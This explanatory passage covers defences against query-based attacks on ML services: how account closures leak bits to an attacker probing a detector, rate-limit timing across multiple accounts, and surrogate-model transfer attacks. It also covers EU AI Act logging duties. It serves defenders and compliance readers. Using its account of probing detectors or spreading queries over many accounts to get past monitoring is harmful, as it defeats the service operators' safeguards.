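When a service visibly rejects a query or closes an account, the attacker can infer that the last query probably triggered the detector because it was too similar to earlier ones. The attacker can then adjust the next query.

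Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who opens accounts just to study when the service closes them. They estimated that each closure could reveal about 5.6 bits of information, roughly as much as learning which of 50 equally likely possibilities is true. The service can reveal less by waiting to close an account until its query count reaches the next power of two, such as 64 or 128. Each closure would then reveal at most 4.4 bits, but each account would last longer, so an ordinary attack might need only half as many.

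Li and colleagues preferred to reject individual queries, so that an honest customer flagged by mistake loses one answer instead of their account. But the attacker sees every refusal immediately, so the method works well only if the service catches nearly all of the attack's queries. The service could instead return misleading answers, though Li and colleagues note that this takes more computing and record-keeping. Honest customers flagged by mistake would also get false answers.

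Whichever response the service chooses, it should keep detection flags out of the activity log that customers can see.

### How much does a rate limit slow an attack?

The attack in OWASP's example, with 10,000 queries at one a minute, takes about 167 hours from a single account. With $Q$ queries, $m$ accounts and a limit of $r$ queries per account per hour, the time is

$$T = \frac{Q}{m\,r}$$

The table uses OWASP's limit of 60 queries an hour.

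| Accounts | 10,000 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 hours | 17 hours |
| 10 | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |

Many services can't set such a strict limit. Chen and colleagues reported that in 2019 Google's Cloud Vision allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, enough to send 10,000 in less than six minutes. OWASP also accepts that rate limits may be unsuitable for security systems that must check all traffic, such as mail filters.

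OWASP suggests limiting total use across all accounts and making accounts harder to open, for example by checking identity. A total limit slows an attacker with many accounts, but the attacker could use up the limit and lock out honest customers. Identity checks avoid that problem and also strengthen the detector that closes accounts.

A rate limit does nothing against a transfer attack that the attacker has prepared entirely on a surrogate model, and the log contains no similar queries from before the attack. If the attacker trained the surrogate on the service's own responses, the rate limit may have slowed that training.

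### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes logging a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out the three purposes the logs must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
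- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping deployers, the organisations that use the system, to monitor its operation

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields to record, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the results.

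A log of inputs and outputs can serve all three purposes, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*. Providers may also need to record what people did with the outputs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from poor delegation or oversight. For example, if a loan officer overrules a model, the model's score alone won't explain the decision.

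These duties don't apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

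Article 21 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a competent authority obtain logs under the provider's control by making a reasoned request, but Article 12 doesn't make the logs public. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. OWASP says Article 12 calls for record-keeping over several years, but the article sets no such period for individual entries.

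No article of the Act expressly requires a service to show users its confidence scores. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be clear enough for deployers to interpret their outputs, and their instructions must state the system's overall accuracy. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. A bank could probably give a rejected applicant those reasons in words and keep the exact score in its log. It would be harder to withhold scores from the bank's staff if they needed them to interpret the model's answers.
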